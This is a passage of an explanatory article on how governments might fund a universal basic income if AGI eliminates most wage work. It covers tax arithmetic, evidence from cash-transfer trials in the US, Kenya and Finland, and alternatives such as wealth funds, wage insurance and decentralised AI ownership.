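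A Google DeepMind paper, *Economic Policy for AGI*, assessed 24 policies and recommended a phased strategy built on a negative income tax. This tax is attractive because spending rises only as people lose earnings, and nobody has to predict how many jobs will disappear. However, the assessment was automated, so it is not evidence of how real people would respond.

Taxes are the harder part, because governments rely heavily on taxing wages. Khosla, a venture capitalist who was an early investor in OpenAI, puts American labour income at $15 trillion a year and expects most of it to go away, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%*. Suppose that the other half of a $30 trillion economy is capital income, such as profits, interest and rent. Suppose also that $3.6 trillion of federal revenue comes from wages and $1.6 trillion from capital.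 These are rough figures, but they give average tax rates of 24% on wages and 10.7% on capital income:

revenue = 24% × wages + 10.7% × capital income

The table shows four cases at these rates, with amounts in trillions of dollars. The last column shows the capital income tax rate needed to raise $8.44 trillion, enough to match today's revenue and pay for the UBI, if the wage tax stayed at 24%.

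| Case | Wages | Capital income | Revenue at today's rates | Capital tax rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 15 | 15 | 5.2 | 32% |
| Half of wages become capital income | 7.5 | 22.5 | 4.2 | 30% |
| 80% of wages become capital income | 3 | 27 | 3.6 | 29% |
| The same, and the economy doubles | 3 | 57 | 6.8 | 14% |

If nobody changed the tax system, revenue would fall by almost a third just as people needed the payments. But the lost wages would go to the owners of capital, so a government could still afford the UBI if it taxed capital income at about three times today's rate. If the economy doubled in size, a modest tax increase would be enough. Doubling takes about four years at the 18% annual growth in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, but 35 years at 2%.

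Raising taxes on capital is difficult because companies can move profits abroad and shareholders can put off selling. Khosla proposes taxing capital gains at the same rates as ordinary income, but this would raise far too little. The top federal rates are 20% on long-term gains and 37% on ordinary income, so even if Americans realised $2 trillion of gains a year, the extra 17 percentage points would bring in at most $340 billion, about a tenth of what the UBI costs. Khosla also wants to use that revenue to abolish income tax for people who earn less than $100,000, so it would not be available for the UBI.

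A payment of $12,000 would also replace only part of what people lost, since $15 trillion in wages is about $55,600 per adult. Replacing all the lost wages in the last row of the table would require a 29% tax on capital income, or 61% without the growth.

Khosla answers that people will need less money. He predicts that by 2040 an income of $10,000 will buy more than $100,000 does now, housing included. Food and medical advice could become that cheap if machines did nearly all the work, but city housing probably couldn't, because land would stay scarce.

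Dynan and colleagues give a reason not to count on growth alone, citing a Congressional Budget Office projection that an extra half a percentage point of annual productivity growth would raise revenue by only 0.14% of GDP after 30 years. The budget would improve mainly because benefits and other spending would grow more slowly than the economy. A UBI fixed at $1,000 a month would get cheaper in the same way, by leaving the people who depend on it further behind. The most disruptive of their four scenarios, in which the economy loses 6% of its workers and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth, is mild compared with the outcome Goertzel forecasts.

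### What the trials found

Three large trials are the best-known evidence on what people do with regular payments that have no conditions.

| Trial | Recipients | Payment | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, 2020–2023 | 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois | $1,000 a month for three years | 2,000 similar people who received $50 a month |
| GiveDirectly, Kenya, from 2018 | More than 20,000 people in 195 villages | About $0.75 a day for 12 years or for two years, or a lump sum of about $500 | 100 villages without payments |
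| Finland, 2017–2018 | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month for two years | Other unemployed people on ordinary benefits |

OpenResearch, a non-profit group that Sam Altman helped fund, found that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were two percentage points less likely to have a job. They used much of the extra time for leisure. Their stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but both effects had faded by the second.

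In Kenya, recipients did not work less overall during roughly the first two years, but they shifted from wage work to running their own small businesses. People promised 12 years of payments started more businesses than those promised two, although both groups had received the same amount by then. A reliable future income therefore seems to affect what people do now, which short trials can't show.

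The Finnish recipients worked about six days more in the second year than the comparison group, though a change in unemployment benefit rules that year makes this hard to interpret. They also rated their lives 7.3 out of 10 on average, while the comparison group averaged 6.8. Fewer than a third of the recipients answered the survey, and contented people may have been more likely to reply. In *Basic Income Is Posthumanist*, Bryson (2025) says that a colleague at the Hertie School in Berlin taught the experiment as a failure, but Bryson thought the wellbeing result was interesting.

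These results are good evidence against the fear that people will stop working as soon as they get free money. Whether people keep working matters a great deal today because a UBI depends on taxing workers, but it would matter much less if machines did most of the work.

The trials provide little evidence about what happens when people can't find work. The American recipients had household incomes of about $30,000 before the trial, so the payment added about 40% to their income rather than replacing it. The Finnish recipients had already lost their jobs, but they were looking for new ones in an economy with plenty of openings. Donors or existing budgets funded the trials, so none of them tested the taxes that a national scheme would need.

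### Inflation, dependence and purpose

Some critics expect a UBI to push up prices until people can buy no more than before. This is most likely if a government creates or borrows the money. If it taxes the owners of capital instead, some of their spending moves to other people, and prices rise mainly for things that poorer households buy and producers can't easily supply more of. In an earlier GiveDirectly experiment in Kenya, donors gave cash worth about 15% of the local economy to villages where shops and workshops had spare capacity, and prices rose by only about 0.1%. AGI could also create a lot of spare capacity, but not in land, so landlords might collect a good part of a UBI.

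The objection about dependence is more serious. Bryson points out that a government which can no longer afford to support everyone can "cut off the spigot". Bryson thinks employment protects people because others depend on what they do. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) describes a historical version of the argument, in which democracy and the welfare state may have spread after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed educated workers, who could organise and go on strike. People whose labour nobody needs would not have that leverage.

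Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already pay large sums to people who don't work, above all the elderly. That is a fair reply, but nearly every worker expects to grow old and so has a reason to protect pensions, whereas the owner of a robot factory has little reason to expect to need a UBI.

A UBI would make most people's income depend on governments, which ought to trouble Goertzel especially. He told crypto.news that governments can't solve simpler problems such as hunger, and he fears what political leaders would do with AGI.

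Goertzel regards freedom from compulsory work as a benefit, but he doesn't think money is enough to give people purpose. He wrote in his opinion piece that AI is now replacing careers people spent years preparing for and find fulfilling, such as journalism and programming, and that these people will struggle to meet their need for meaning. The trials can't settle this, because none of them took away anyone's job. The Finnish result suggests that unemployed people feel better with a secure income than with ordinary benefits, but it doesn't show that they feel as well as they would with a job they liked.

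### Countries without AI companies to tax

A government can tax AI profits only if it has some legal authority over the companies that earn them. Most countries have no leading AI company. They could tax what foreign firms sell to their residents, but the poorest countries would raise little that way.

The amount needed to prevent destitution is small by the standards of rich countries. The Kenyan payment of $0.75 a day comes to about $270 a year. Paying it to the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty would cost $216 billion, less than 7% of the price of the American UBI and about as much as rich countries gave in official aid in 2024. This supports Goertzel's view that the obstacle is political. He told Lanum that the solution was to transfer wealth from rich countries to poor ones, and that "nobody wants to do that". But a payment this small would not replace the wages of a factory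 worker or a call-centre clerk, so middle-income countries that depend on exporting cheap labour would need far more.

### Wage insurance, wealth funds and computing power

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paying job. If it covers half, a designer who earned $80,000 and now earns $50,000 gets $15,000 a year. This encourages people to accept new work quickly, but someone who can't find any gets nothing.

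Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, therefore recommends it only for the mildest of three cases, in which American unemployment is about 5%. At 10%, the company would prioritize more generous unemployment insurance. Anthropic considers a basic income only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, alongside public wealth funds and other ways of sharing ownership. Goertzel's forecast belongs in this last case, about which Anthropic admits it is least certain.

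A public wealth fund owns shares on behalf of citizens and can pay them the dividends. Trammell and Ho see this as having an advantage over a UBI because a shareholder can vote on how the company behaves and still receives dividends if it moves abroad. Countries without AI companies could also benefit by owning shares in foreign ones. Governments could give citizens more control by giving them the shares directly, perhaps with limits on selling them.

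The economist Nouriel Roubini, known for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, thinks governments will have to either tax the winners and pay a UBI or take over part of the big technology companies, which he calls "some form of socialism", Ma (2026) reports in *‘Dr. Doom’ Nouriel Roubini says we’re headed for universal basic income*. Roubini considers this an optimistic forecast because it assumes that economic growth will reach 10% a year by 2050. He expects AI and robots to replace a large part of the population over 20 to 25 years, which would give governments far longer to prepare than Goertzel's forecast would.

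The ownership stakes under discussion are small. Ma mentions a report that OpenAI had talked about giving the public a 5% stake, with other AI companies doing the same. To fund $1,000 a month for every American adult from a 5% stake, the companies would have to pay out $65 trillion a year in profits, more than twice the size of the US economy. Norway has a fund large enough that spending 3% of it a year could pay almost $11,000 per person. It has saved about $2 trillion from oil for 5.6 million people, or roughly $360,000 each. But Norway has been paying into the fund since 1996, and an American fund of the same size per adult would need $96 trillion.

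Altman once championed a UBI but has changed his mind. In May 2026 he told The Atlantic that fixed cash payments were not enough by themselves, according to BIEN's *Basic Income Is Proposed by Several AI Leaders* (2026). He now prefers public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of computing power to use or sell. That share would be valuable while chips were scarce. But if computing became very cheap, the share would lose value as wages fell for people who compete with machines, so it would be poor insurance against losing a job to them. People could still use the computing power, but they couldn't sell it for enough to pay the rent.

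### Decentralised ownership

Goertzel's alternative is to prevent a few companies or governments from owning AGI. He told TechRadar that any single party controlling AGI would steer it towards that party's narrow interests. He gave Koetsier the models of the internet and the Linux operating system, which have many contributors and no owner who could shut them down. He wants AGI to run the same way, on open code and a network of computers that belong to many people.

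Linux is free for anyone to use, but large companies still make most of the money from running it. The income from AI may be shared even more unequally, because AI needs expensive hardware. Goertzel acknowledged to Koetsier that training a leading model took at least tens of millions of dollars' worth of machines, even with the code freely available. His network would pay people who contribute computing power, but the owner of a warehouse full of processors would earn thousands of times as much as someone with a laptop. Tokens also mostly end up with those who can afford to buy them.

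Decentralisation could still lower the price of AI and make it harder for one company to cut off people's access, both of which would especially help poor countries. But it would not replace a UBI, and might make one harder to fund, because a government would find it difficult to tax or seize a network that has no owner and is spread over 50 countries.

### Laws and pilots by late 2026

No national government appears to have introduced a basic income in response to job losses from AI. Britain has come closest. Ma reports that its investment minister said early in 2026 that the government was weighing a UBI to support workers in industries that AI threatens. In the United States, senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill in November 2025 that would make large employers report layoffs caused by AI. The bill would help measure the problem but would not provide payments to anyone.

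American states have mostly tried to slow automation or help people change jobs. Brookings, a Washington think tank, lists emerging state policies that require a human to stay involved in automated decisions or give workers a "right to retraining". Retraining helps only as long as some occupations still employ people.

Better trials may be coming. Anthropic has committed $200 million to research that includes large tests of economic policies, though as of June it had not described the first test. The most useful experiment would pay people enough to live on, for many years, in a town where most jobs had gone.
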